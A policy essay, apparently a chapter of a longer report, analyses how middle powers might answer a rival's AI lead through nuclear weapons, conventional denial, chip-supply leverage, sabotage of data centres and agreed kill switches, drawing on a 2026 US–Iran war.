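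Japan's current debate is about whether to allow American nuclear weapons into the country. The government plans to revise its three main security documents by the end of 2026, and *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that it is considering an emergency exception to its third non-nuclear principle, which bars such weapons from entering. The exception would be modeled on an answer that Katsuya Okada gave as foreign minister in 2010. He said that if Japan could not be safe without a port call by a nuclear-armed American ship, the government of the day would have to decide and stake its political future on the decision. Akira Kawasaki (2026), a Japanese disarmament campaigner, notes that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi has ruled out both a Japanese bomb and sharing American ones.

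The Mainichi newspaper, cited in Xinhua's *Japan PM's Office pressed JIP to go further in calling for review* (2026), attributes the timing partly to a nuclear-armed cruise missile that the United States is developing for its submarines. The missile should enter service after 2032, and the submarines could call at the American base in Yokosuka. The Japan Innovation Party, Takaichi's coalition partner, wants a "realistic review" of the ban. It also wants nuclear-powered submarines as soon as possible, while Takaichi's own Liberal Democratic Party prefers to study them first (Xinhua's *Japan's ruling coalition to discuss year-end security policy revision*, 2026).

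There is strong opposition in Japan to making an exception to the non-nuclear principles. Several members of a Liberal Democratic policy panel were wary of one on 1 December, according to China News Service (2026). Five days later the party's policy chief, Takayuki Kobayashi, said he had not ruled one out, and opposition politicians on the same television programme rejected the idea. Local assemblies have sent parliament nearly 300 petitions defending the principles since Takaichi took office, according to China Central Television (2026). Chinese state media have an interest in making Japan look divided and dangerous, but here they mostly repeat Japanese reports.

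An emergency exception would tie Japan more closely to the American deterrent and make a Japanese bomb less likely for now. It would not help if American missiles could no longer reach their targets.

### The costs that hold them back

South Korea and Japan both promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. A member may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, in 2003. Either country would struggle to build weapons secretly while still a member. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, so Japan could not take much from its stock unnoticed.

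American law requires sanctions on almost any new country that explodes a nuclear device. The United States imposed them on India and Pakistan after their 1998 tests but lifted most of them within about three years, so sanctions can be brief when the United States wants good relations with a country. South Korea and Japan would be far more vulnerable to sanctions than India was because they depend heavily on trade. South Korea also imports all the uranium for the reactors that supply about a third of its electricity.

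Washington could also threaten to withdraw its protection. President Park Chung-hee began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States pulled about 20,000 soldiers out of South Korea. In 1976, under heavy American pressure, his government cancelled the purchase of a French reprocessing plant. The episode is the best historical evidence that fear of abandonment can lead an ally to seek nuclear weapons, and equally good evidence that its protector can stop it.

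*The Need for a Cost-Benefit Analysis for Nuclear Debate in Japan*, an essay from APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific policy experts, argues that the costs of nuclear weapons for Japan appear to outweigh the benefits unless the alliance with the United States collapses. It adds that American approval would be indispensable, and that Japan might have to start early because a credible force takes so long to build. Japan would therefore need American approval to prepare for the end of the alliance.

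The greatest danger in building nuclear weapons is an attack before they are ready. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and the United States and Israel struck Iran's nuclear plants in June 2025. American officials considered attacking China's programme before its first test in 1964 but decided against it. North Korea avoided such an attack partly because its artillery could hit Seoul. South Korea could do serious conventional damage to North Korea, but much less to China. While American forces remain in the country, an attack on South Korea's nuclear plants would risk war with the United States, so the danger would be greatest if those forces left.

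### Does an AI lead make the bomb more attractive?

The usual argument for why South Korea and Japan would build nuclear weapons is that America's promise to defend them would lose value if an AI leader could threaten America's forces, or if an American AI leader no longer needed its allies. They would then have to protect themselves. Hoell links South Korea's debate to fears of abandonment. Brad Roberts, who wrote the preface to Hoell's study, thinks that one or a few allies could plausibly acquire nuclear weapons as part of a new division of labour, though he accepts that this might set off a cascade of proliferation.

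The polling gives the argument only limited support. The Asan Institute found in 2026 that 59% of South Koreans trusted Washington to use nuclear weapons to defend them, ten points more than a year earlier. Support for a South Korean bomb also rose, from 76% to 80%. If distrust were the main cause, support should have fallen as trust rose. In August, however, Trump cut American participation in a joint exercise with South Korea, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, September 2, 2026*. Bloomberg, quoted by Goddard (2026) in *Majority of South Koreans Want Nuclear Arms*, connected that decision to a Gallup poll that found 65% support for nuclear weapons. But Gallup's figure is lower than Asan's, and the questions differed, so the two polls cannot show whether the cut changed anyone's mind.

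None of these surveys measured the effect of AI, so any link between an AI lead and a decision to build nuclear weapons is theoretical. That link would work differently depending on which state leads.

A Chinese lead in AI would give South Korea and Japan the strongest reason to want nuclear weapons, because it could make American missiles unreliable against China. It would also make those weapons hardest to finish and least useful. Both countries are within easy reach of Chinese missiles, and their submarines would sail in waters where China can most easily build sensor networks. In 2017 China restricted tourism to South Korea and put economic pressure on one of South Korea's largest companies because the country had accepted an American missile defence battery, a much smaller step than building a bomb.

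The table combines the chance that a programme survives ten years of building with the chance that a finished force could deliver a warhead. The second figure comes from the earlier calculation for a British submarine, so it overstates a new nuclear state's chances. The annual risks are illustrative.

| China's AI lead | Chance each year that China stops the programme | Chance of finishing in ten years | Chance that the finished force lands a warhead | Both together |
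|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5% | 60% | 84% | 50% |
| Large | 15% | 20% | 28% | 6% |
| Decisive | 30% | 3% | 4% | 0.1% |

Building faster would help with only one of these problems. If South Korea finished in five years instead of ten, the last figure would still be under 1%.

A young arsenal is also easier to destroy than a mature one. If South Korea put its first warheads on ten mobile launchers, and China had an independent 60% chance of finding and destroying each one, China's chance of destroying all ten would be below 1%. If the chance for each launcher were 95%, the chance of destroying all ten would be 60%. With forty launchers, that would fall to 13%, but South Korea would first have to get through the years when it had only ten.

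A South Korean nuclear force that China could defeat might still deter North Korea, which has no lead in AI, unless China shared its sensors and defences with Kim Jong Un. Most of South Korea's debate about nuclear weapons is about the North Korean threat.

**An American lead** in AI gives South Korea and Japan less reason to build nuclear weapons, because defending them would put fewer American cities at risk. But the United States must also be willing to defend them. It already leads in AI, and its allies' doubts in 2026 come from its politics. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why U.S. Allies in Asia Are Chasing Nuclear Energy* mentions that the United States diverted missile interceptors from South Korea to the Middle East, and reports serious interest in nuclear weapons in both capitals.

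Washington would also be the first to know about a secret programme, since its officers work inside both countries' defence systems. It could stop one without bombing an ally, by repeating its threats of the 1970s and also threatening to cut off access to its best AI models, which it has already withheld from allied citizens once. South Korea could threaten in return to withhold the memory chips that American AI companies need.

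If the United States leads in AI, latency may therefore be more useful to its allies than the bomb. Three months after Yoon's remark in 2023, the United States promised South Korea a larger part in nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This suggests that an ally can win reassurance by talking about building a bomb, though Washington had other reasons to offer it. An ally that could build one quickly has more bargaining power, as long as the United States still cares whether it does. If a hostile state leads, latency deters very little, because that state can destroy the enrichment and reprocessing plants before they produce material for a single weapon.

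AI might also shorten the work of designing a warhead and running the necessary plants. The benefit would depend on South Korea's or Japan's access to the models, and American companies try to stop theirs from assisting with nuclear weapons. Even with AI, either country would still have to build a reprocessing plant and deploy submarines.

A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive AI lead within a few years has its best chance of finishing a bomb if it starts now, but the rival also has its best reason to attack before the bomb is finished. South Korea is more likely to start first, and Japan might follow. The Star (2026), covering the CSIS survey, reports that support for nuclear weapons in either country could rise more if the other acquired them than if the United States cut its troops. Respondents were answering a hypothetical question, however, and nearly 80% of the Japanese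 elites surveyed still opposed a national bomb or were unsure about it.

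## Conventional defence against an AI-superior military

A country that can't finish a nuclear weapon in time can still try to make its territory too hard to conquer. This is deterrence by denial, and it doesn't depend on the enemy believing a threat of retaliation. Nuclear states need it too, because few enemies would expect Britain or France to use nuclear weapons to defend a border town.

### Hiding, scattering and fighting on

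Taiwan has the best-known plan of this kind, the "porcupine strategy", which the American naval analyst William Murray first proposed. *Taiwan's defence against multifaceted threats* lists its main elements as dispersed and hardened positions near the coast, mobile anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles, sea mines, drones and small missile boats. Each weapon is cheap enough to lose, and an attacker has to find hundreds of them instead of a few large bases. The Stimson Center's *Runway Trap* recommends that Taiwan apply the same idea to the air. Because Taiwan's fighters depend on a handful of airfields that Chinese missiles could wreck, the report favours using mobile missiles and drones to make the sky dangerous for both sides.

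According to the Heritage Foundation (2025), Taiwan has bought 57 HIMARS, truck-mounted launchers whose rockets reach 80 kilometres, and has ordered missiles that reach 300 kilometres. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so the rockets can hit a fleet approaching Taiwan's beaches, and the missiles could hit the Chinese ports where it loads. Taiwan aims to survive until the United States intervenes, because it doesn't expect to win alone.

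Units must also be able to keep fighting after they lose their headquarters, which means giving local commanders their orders and ammunition in advance. This is much safer than giving commanders advance authority to launch nuclear weapons, because a conventional rocket fired by mistake cannot destroy a city.

### What AI did for the attacker in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, in the first war in which American forces used frontier AI on a large scale. The Americans' main AI tool was Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. Anthropic's Claude was built into it. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* quotes American commanders as saying that AI cut some work from hours or days to seconds. Warnings that had taken 20 to 30 minutes to reach a cockpit now took two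 or three seconds.

The table shows how many targets American forces struck. The first-day figure comes from the Washington Institute. The others come from three fact sheets by CENTCOM, the American military command for the Middle East: *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026), one covering the first 29 days, and one dated 6 April.

| Days since the war began | Targets struck so far | Average per day since the previous row |
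|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 13 | About 6,000 | 420 |
| 29 | More than 11,000 | 310 |
| 38 | More than 13,000 | 220 |

The pace of strikes fell by almost four-fifths. Weapons shortages may explain part of the decline, but the Americans were also running out of known targets. By July, the CENTCOM commander had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

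Iran appears to have kept a large missile stock through the American strikes of 2026. That April, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff announced that the strikes had destroyed about 80% of Iran's air defences and hit 450 missile stores (Shafaq News, *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran*, 2026). In November, American intelligence estimated, with low confidence, that Iran still had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles (Asharq Al-Awsat, *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles*, 2026). i24NEWS's *Iran still holds half of pre-war missile arsenal* (2026) puts that at about half the pre-war stock. Iran fired some of the missing missiles, and some of the remaining ones may be new, so these figures can't show how many the bombing destroyed. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce 50 ballistic missiles a month, despite US-Israeli strikes* suggests that the stock could grow by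 about 600 a year.

Killing Iran's leaders did not end the war either. The first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and later ones killed much of the political and military elite. According to AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026), Iran replaced them quickly and fought on. Iran had prepared for this by dividing its Revolutionary Guards into provincial commands that could operate without Tehran.

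Iran's mines may be the least expensive defence that has worked. CENTCOM said it had damaged or destroyed more than 30 minelaying vessels in the first 13 days. But Rudaw (2026) reported that on 28 November the Revolutionary Guards said two more tankers had hit mines near the Strait of Hormuz. The Guards have an interest in frightening shipping companies, but traffic through the strait had almost stopped.

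Iran had lost its leaders and most of its air defences, but nine months later it was still fighting the country with the best AI. This is encouraging for other middle powers, within limits. Iran's ability to keep fighting did not deter the attack. Iran has about 45 times the area of Taiwan, which gives it far more room to hide missiles. The American lead in AI was not decisive, and nobody can separate its effect from that of ordinary air superiority. Because the attackers fought mainly from the air and sea, the war also provides little evidence on whether AI would help an army take and hold ground.

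Fast targeting also produced serious mistakes. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Pentagon has not published its findings, but O'Connor cites media reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. A defender who moves weapons often and leaves decoys behind can exploit outdated intelligence, since a system that works in seconds may rely on information that is months old. This tactic endangers civilians who live near the places the weapons have left.

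### Does AI favour the defender?

James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, guesses that AI would favour defenders once more than one state has it. AI makes weapons more accurate and targets easier to find, which hurts attackers more because they have to leave cover and cross open ground to take territory.

The war in Ukraine supports this view. The Institute for the Study of War estimates that Russia took about 4,200 square kilometres in 2024, and Ukraine estimates that more than 400,000 Russian soldiers were killed or wounded that year. That is roughly 100 casualties per square kilometre, and at its 2024 pace Russia would need more than a century to conquer the rest of the country. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute estimated in early 2025 that small drones caused 60–70% of Russian equipment losses, even though most of Ukraine's small attack drones never reached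 their targets. Ukraine's 2023 offensive had stalled in Russian minefields, so drones and mines helped whichever side was defending. However, neither side in this war had a large lead in AI.

The war over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 was more one-sided. Azerbaijan had modern Turkish and Israeli drones, and the Armenian forces had no effective defence against them. Azerbaijan won back much of the disputed territory in 44 days. Fearon himself cites it as a case of an early adopter of new technology taking land. Azerbaijan was also richer and had the larger army, so drones were not the only reason it won.

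Faster targeting may help a defender at first and then help the attacker. A landing ship crossing the Taiwan Strait at 15 knots is in the open for nearly five hours, while a truck-mounted launcher may be exposed for only five minutes when it fires. If both sides need an hour to turn a sighting into a strike, the ships are in danger but the truck leaves before it can be hit. Cutting the hour to ten minutes puts the ships in more danger and still leaves the truck safe, but cutting it to one minute endangers the truck too. AI can't shorten a missile's flight, however, so the attacker would need armed drones or aircraft already overhead. In Iran, where American forces had destroyed most of the air defences, they attacked almost a third of their 13,000 targets as the targets appeared. A defender's money may therefore be best spent on keeping enemy aircraft away from its launchers.

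A rough calculation shows how much depends on who has the better AI. In 2020 the United States approved the sale to Taiwan of 100 coastal launchers with 400 Harpoon anti-ship missiles. The expected number of hits is the number of missiles multiplied by the share of launchers that survive, the share of surviving launchers that receive targets, and the chance that a missile gets through and hits. The percentages below are illustrative.

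| Who has advanced AI | Launchers that survive | Survivors that receive targets | Chance that a missile hits | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 90% | 90% | 20% | 65 |
| Both sides | 50% | 90% | 40% | 72 |
| Only the attacker | 10% | 30% | 20% | 2 |

When both sides have AI, Taiwan loses half its launchers but still does slightly better than before, as Fearon would expect. If only China has it, the defence collapses because the losses multiply. The last row probably overstates how well Taiwan would do, since Chinese ships with better AI would also shoot down more missiles.

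Fearon thinks that a state able to find every intrusion in its own networks while disabling its enemy's networks could gain a great deal, at least for a short time. He doesn't know whether that is realistic, or whether the victim would notice in advance. If both sides could break into each other's systems, he expects this to favour peace slightly, because neither could trust a complicated operation to work. He recommends backup communications and secure control systems. Simple mines are another safeguard because, once in the water, they need no launcher or radio link. Fearon also mentions smarter mines that a defender could control remotely, but a state with superior AI might block the signal.

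The middle power would have some time to prepare, because a lead in AI takes effect on the battlefield only after factories have built the new weapons and soldiers have learned to use them. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compares an army that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. The delay could be shorter next time, since American forces have now used an AI system, Maven, in a major war.

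### Keeping conventional missiles safe

Denial, like a nuclear threat, fails if the attacker can destroy the defender's weapons before they fire. In *The Conventional Balance of Terror* (2025), Lim and Fearon argue that American forces in the western Pacific now have this problem. These forces depend on large ships and fixed bases, and the Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China had about 900 short-range, 1,300 medium-range and 500 intermediate-range ballistic missiles, most of which can carry conventional warheads. Some American planners want to blind China's missile forces early in a war. Lim and Fearon think this would probably fail, and would also give China a reason to strike first.

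One proposal is a conventional version of the American nuclear triad. The United States would spread long-range missiles among submarines at sea, bombers that can scatter or stay airborne, and trucks on the move, all linked by communications that can survive an attack. China would then have to choose between a small first strike that achieved little and a huge one that might provoke a much larger war and still miss most of the launchers. Chinese military experts seem to take the idea seriously. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Evolving Counter-Intervention Capabilities* (2024), they expect dispersal to help American and allied forces survive.

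A war game that CSIS published in 2023 shows the danger of not dispersing forces. The United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and up to 20 cruisers and destroyers, a quarter of all it has. The Chinese invasion still failed in most of the 24 runs, but China won when Taiwan fought alone. Neither side had a decisive lead in AI in the game. The results suggest that denial can defeat an invasion only when a strong ally joins in, and for a middle power that ally may itself be the AI leader.

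South Korea and Japan could copy much of the triad without buying bombers. Both have submarines and trucks, and Lim and Fearon mention a system that launches cruise missiles from ordinary transport aircraft. Conventional forces need far more survivors than nuclear ones, though. One submarine with 40 nuclear warheads may be enough to deter an enemy, while 40 conventional missiles might sink a few ships. A country at war therefore has to replace what it loses. If factories make a fixed number of missiles each month and the enemy destroys a fixed share of the stock, the stock eventually settles at

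monthly production ÷ share destroyed each month

A country that built 50 missiles a month, Iran's reported rate, and lost a tenth of its stock every month would end up with 500 missiles. If an AI leader could find and destroy half the stock every month, the country would end up with 100, provided its factories survived.

Communications may be harder to protect than launchers. About an hour before Russia's invasion in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems used by Ukraine's armed forces and many other customers. Ukraine recovered partly by switching to Starlink, which belongs to the American company SpaceX. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes how, later in 2022, Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian warships in Crimea lost their connection and washed ashore because Elon Musk had decided not to activate the service there. In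 2026 the imaging company Planet Labs withheld satellite pictures of Iran at the White House's request. Gupta adds that a supplier could slow a service down or quietly make its AI less accurate, and the customer might not be able to prove it. A middle power that fears American pressure would need its own drones to relay messages and spot targets, even if they were worse than American satellite services.

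An attacker might also try to win before the defence can organise itself. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, warns that China could paralyse Taiwan with spies, malware and drones hidden on the island before the war. It cites Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields with smuggled drones and Israel's surprise attack on Iran, both in June 2025. Earlier attempts to topple a government with a first strike, in Iraq in 2003 and Ukraine in 2022, did not bring quick victories, and Iran survived another in 2026. But Taiwan is smaller and would have less time to recover.

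### What denial cannot stop

A state that leads in AI and wants concessions instead of territory does not have to send troops across open ground. Iran could not prevent 13,000 strikes on its territory, and a country with better air defences would still suffer if the attacker sent enough cheap missiles and drones. Better shelters and spare power stations would reduce the damage, but the attacker could continue for as long as it was willing to pay for the weapons. Fear of nuclear retaliation might limit attacks on Britain and France, while South Korea and Japan would depend on an ally for that protection.

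Blockades are even harder to defend against, because cheap weapons give the advantage to the side trying to stop ships. The mines and drones that kept tankers out of the Strait of Hormuz would keep them out of Taiwan's ports just as well, and Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy. Coastal missiles could sink Chinese warships that came close, but they would not make shipping companies willing to sail through a minefield. Denial does nothing against tariffs, financial sanctions or a refusal to sell AI.

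Iran could at least put economic and political pressure on its enemies. The war raised oil prices around the world and had cost the American armed forces $48.3 billion by November, about 5% of a year's defence spending. It also contributed to the Republican defeat in that month's elections. An AI leader whose machines did most of the fighting would lose fewer soldiers and could replace its weapons more cheaply, so it would face less pressure at home. Pressure from abroad would depend on whether the country it attacked controlled something it still needed. Few middle powers border a strait like Hormuz, but several make parts of the chips that AI depends on.

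## Threatening chip factories and data centres

Middle powers control much of the supply of chips that AI depends on. Iran can disrupt the world's oil supply through a similar bottleneck because it borders the Strait of Hormuz. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and it sold 44 of them in 2024. Taiwan's TSMC uses them to make most of the world's AI chips. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory those chips need. Japan supplies many of the chemicals used in chipmaking, and the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's machines.

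The finished chips go into data centres that are too large to hide. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months for a decade, and that the computing clusters are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. A one-gigawatt site uses as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces, so an attacker could also target its substations and cooling plant. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

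### Four kinds of pressure

| Method | Who could use it | What the AI leader would lose | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding supply | The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan | Future chips | The leader can retaliate against the supplier's trade |
| Disabling one's own factories | Mainly Taiwan | Future chips, perhaps for years | The owner wrecks its own economy |
| Covert sabotage | States with skilled hackers or agents | A training run, or some weeks of power | A government can't advertise the method without losing it |
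| Open attack | States with missiles or drones in range | Data centres and the chips inside | War with the leader |

An embargo would take effect slowly. Suppose the AI leader imports all its chips and would normally double its stock every year. After one year without imports it would have half the chips it had expected, and after two years a quarter. But its existing chips would keep running its AI models.

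### What Taiwan and the Netherlands have done

The Dutch government has never let ASML sell extreme ultraviolet machines to China, largely because Washington objected, and since 2023 it has restricted some older models too. In September 2025 Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to South Africa on its own initiative, because South Africa wanted to move Taiwan's office out of the capital, but it suspended the limits within days. Neither government has used such restrictions against the United States.

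Using ASML as leverage against the United States would be risky for the Netherlands. ASML makes the light sources for its best machines in San Diego, so Washington could cut off its supply. The Dutch have already faced retaliation from China in a chip dispute. In late 2025, their government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, European carmakers ran short of parts, and the Dutch suspended their order within two months.

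Taiwan could also threaten to destroy its own factories. In 2021 Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in *Parameters*, the US Army War College's journal, that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded, so that conquest would bring China no chips. Taiwanese officials disliked the idea. Chen Ming-tong, then the intelligence chief, said in 2022 that nobody needed to blow up the plants because they could not run without foreign equipment. The defence minister said in 2023 that Taiwan would not tolerate anyone else destroying them. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the most advanced chipmaking machines.

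Losing the plants would hurt TSMC's American customers first, because American export rules already keep its best chips from China. The threat gives Washington a reason to defend Taiwan, much as a catalytic nuclear posture is meant to draw in a patron. That reason is weakening as TSMC makes more of its advanced chips in Arizona. If China became the AI leader, it would probably have done so with its own chips, so Taiwan and the Netherlands would have little to withhold.

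Britain has less to withhold. A reader of Forethought's proposal for middle powers pointed out that the government could take over Google DeepMind and the chip designer Arm, which are still registered in Britain. But Google would keep its data centres abroad, and DeepMind's researchers could leave.

### Deterring a bid for dominance with sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025 that states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a play on the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that feared domination would begin by spying on its rival's AI projects. It could then use hackers or insiders to spoil training runs, openly attack data centres and their power plants with malware, and finally bomb them. If every leading state expected such sabotage, none would gain by racing ahead.

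They think the superpowers are already more or less in this position. To keep it stable, they want governments to spell out in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

A government carries out a nuclear threat after an enemy attacks, but it would have to carry out a sabotage threat before the enemy gained a decisive lead, on evidence that it was about to. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Politicians may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late. Rendall and colleagues accept that a government might still risk war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, if a rival's AI were plainly improving itself very fast. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, adds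 that this kind of deterrence would probably be temporary, because better chips and algorithms keep changing what a government would have to sabotage.

### Could a middle power make the threat?

A few middle powers have missiles that could reach some data centres in the United States or China. British attack submarines carry Tomahawk cruise missiles with a range of about 1,600 kilometres, and French ones carry a missile with a range of about 1,000. Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, is roughly 200 kilometres from the Atlantic. But Britain buys its Tomahawks from the United States, so it would be attacking its own supplier. South Korean and Japanese missiles could hit some Chinese sites, though China has built many of its data centres far inland.

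Cyberattacks might work better than missile strikes, and sabotage through suppliers is also possible. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that American data centres rely on Chinese factories for key components, which gives China an opportunity for sabotage that Britain and France lack. But an AI leader would have the best tools for finding intruders.

American retaliation would hit a smaller and more dependent economy. British banks and public services run partly on American cloud computing, and an American government under attack could switch it off and stop servicing Britain's Trident missiles.

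The hardest part may be knowing when to act. Satellites can photograph a data centre and measure its heat, but they cannot show whether it is serving customers or training a system that will end the balance of power. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the leader makes a bid for dominance, and that a middle power's spies would recognise a real bid 80% of the time and raise a false alarm in 10% of other years. Only about 30% of their warnings would then be right, so a government that bombed data centres on such a warning would start a war over a false alarm about 70% of the time.

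If an attack turned out to be a mistake, spoiling a training run would do less harm than destroying a chip factory or data centre. But it might delay the leader by only a few weeks, and the leader would then repair the flaw.

### Iran's attack on Amazon's data centres

Iran has already openly attacked data centres, though in the Gulf and not in the United States. On 1 March 2026, the day after the American and Israeli campaign began, drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and an explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which tracks data-centre reliability, called it the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of this size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military.

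Amazon divides each cloud region into "availability zones", separate sites that can take over from one another after a fire or power cut. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this design failed because the drones knocked out two of the three Emirati zones at once. Water from the fire crews added to the structural and electrical damage. In April a second Bahraini zone failed, and that whole region went offline.

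On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or in one of its three zones in the UAE (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). Engineers were still working on the other two. Amazon promised its Bahraini customers another update in early 2027. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that most customers in both countries had already moved elsewhere, using backups or whatever data they could still copy.

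A few drones had put a cloud region out of action for more than half a year. But the damage fell mainly on businesses in the Gulf, and it did not stop the American bombing. Amazon was spending $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, and almost all of it was out of Iran's reach. Matt Garman, who runs AWS, told CNN that he was as enthusiastic as ever about long-term investment in the region, according to a report carried by the television station KRDO.

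Iran then threatened further strikes as a deterrent. The Express Tribune (2026) reported in April that channels linked to the Revolutionary Guards had named 18 companies as potential targets, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. That month Iran's armed forces also released a video naming Stargate, a $30 billion AI campus planned near Abu Dhabi. Cook (2026) reported on 30 November that Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, had warned that Iran could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" by attacking data centres in the region if American strikes resumed.

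Stephen N R (2026), in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare*, found no evidence that Iran could do that much damage, because American AI does not depend only on the Gulf. The threat could become more serious if Washington comes to rely on Gulf states to expand its computing quickly, a future described in CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*.

The UAE has responded much as a nuclear state would to a threat against its missile silos. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites Reuters, which learned from unnamed officials and executives that planners were replacing the single 26-square-kilometre campus with smaller sites across the country. The planners were also considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, air defences and duplicate systems. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan. If the UAE carries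 it out, Iran will need many more drones to do the same damage.

### Agreed kill switches

A middle power would not need drones if the AI leader agreed to make its data centres easy to disable. Forethought's proposal to trade chips for AI access includes kill switches as a late safeguard, and one version would put the data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as space.

Forethought credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. According to Semafor, the group's 2026 plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, calls for the United States and China to pause frontier research together. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and the chips there would stop working unless China kept sending encrypted "continue" messages. China would put its data centres in Canada on the same terms.

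Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* doubts that this would work. A cheating state could disable the switches in secret, send troops to defend the buildings, copy its models out before anyone noticed, or build elsewhere. Destroying the data centres would achieve little unless the other side also destroyed the chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them.

The other side would also have to be willing to enforce the deal. Fear of retaliation, which stops governments from attacking in a nuclear standoff, would here stop them from enforcing the deal, because a state that destroyed its rival's data centres could expect to lose its own. The essay suggests letting reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval if they detect cheating. As with automatic nuclear retaliation, a false alarm could then trigger an attack, in this case destroying a large part of the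 world economy.

Middle powers could lose the most if everyone used their switches. Under Plan A, countries other than the United States and China would together have 45% of the world's computing power by 2040. Each country could also keep some older chips in storage, beyond the reach of the switches. The United States would own 80% of those chips and this group 12%. If only the stored chips were left, the middle powers' share of computing power would fall from 45% to at most 12%, and America's would rise from 35% to 80%.

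*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes an international organisation that would hold most frontier computing in a few secure sites, with collective off-switches for member states. It is hard to choose how many members should have to agree to a shutdown. If any one of five countries could shut the sites down, and each had a 1% chance a year of doing so wrongly, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be about 5% a year. If all five had to agree, the AI leader could block a shutdown by winning over one of them.

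Washington has little reason to accept any of this while it leads. It is easier to imagine the United States having a switch to turn off European data centres. Kellerman worries in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that American tracking requirements could lead to one. Nvidia has confirmed that its AI chips can already report their location.

### Why the leverage fades

*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, models how long strikes on data centres would keep a country from training a model of a given size. It allows for the growth in chip supply and for better algorithms, which let a country train an equally capable model with fewer chips. A simpler calculation shows why both matter. If a country's stock of chips doubles every year and its suppliers keep delivering, the number of months it needs to replace a destroyed share f is

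12 × log₂(1 + f)

| Share of chips destroyed | Months to regain the old stock | Months to regain the old training capacity, if algorithms also become twice as efficient each year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 4.3 |
| 90% | 11.1 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 12.0 | 8.3 |

If a country's stock of chips doubles every year, losing all of them would set it back by a year at most, because the next year's deliveries would replace them. Recovery would probably take longer, since the new chips need buildings and power, and Amazon had not restored its Bahrain cloud region after six months. An attacker that also stopped chip production would do far more lasting harm, so Taiwan's factories matter more than any one data centre.

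Training a leading model takes a vast cluster, but a trained model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fits on a pocket-sized drive. If the leader kept copies at ten sites and an attacker had an independent 95% chance of destroying each, the attacker would have a 60% chance of destroying them all. With a hundred sites, that falls to 0.6%. The leader would then have something like a second-strike capability for its AI, at a time when the middle power might be losing its nuclear second-strike capability.

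Destroying data centres would still reduce the number of copies of its AI the leader could run, slowing its research and its armed forces for some months. It would not erase what the AI had already designed. If the leader had by then built its interceptors and its submarine-tracking network, operating them would take far less computing than inventing them did.

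## Agreements on human control and on counterforce technologies

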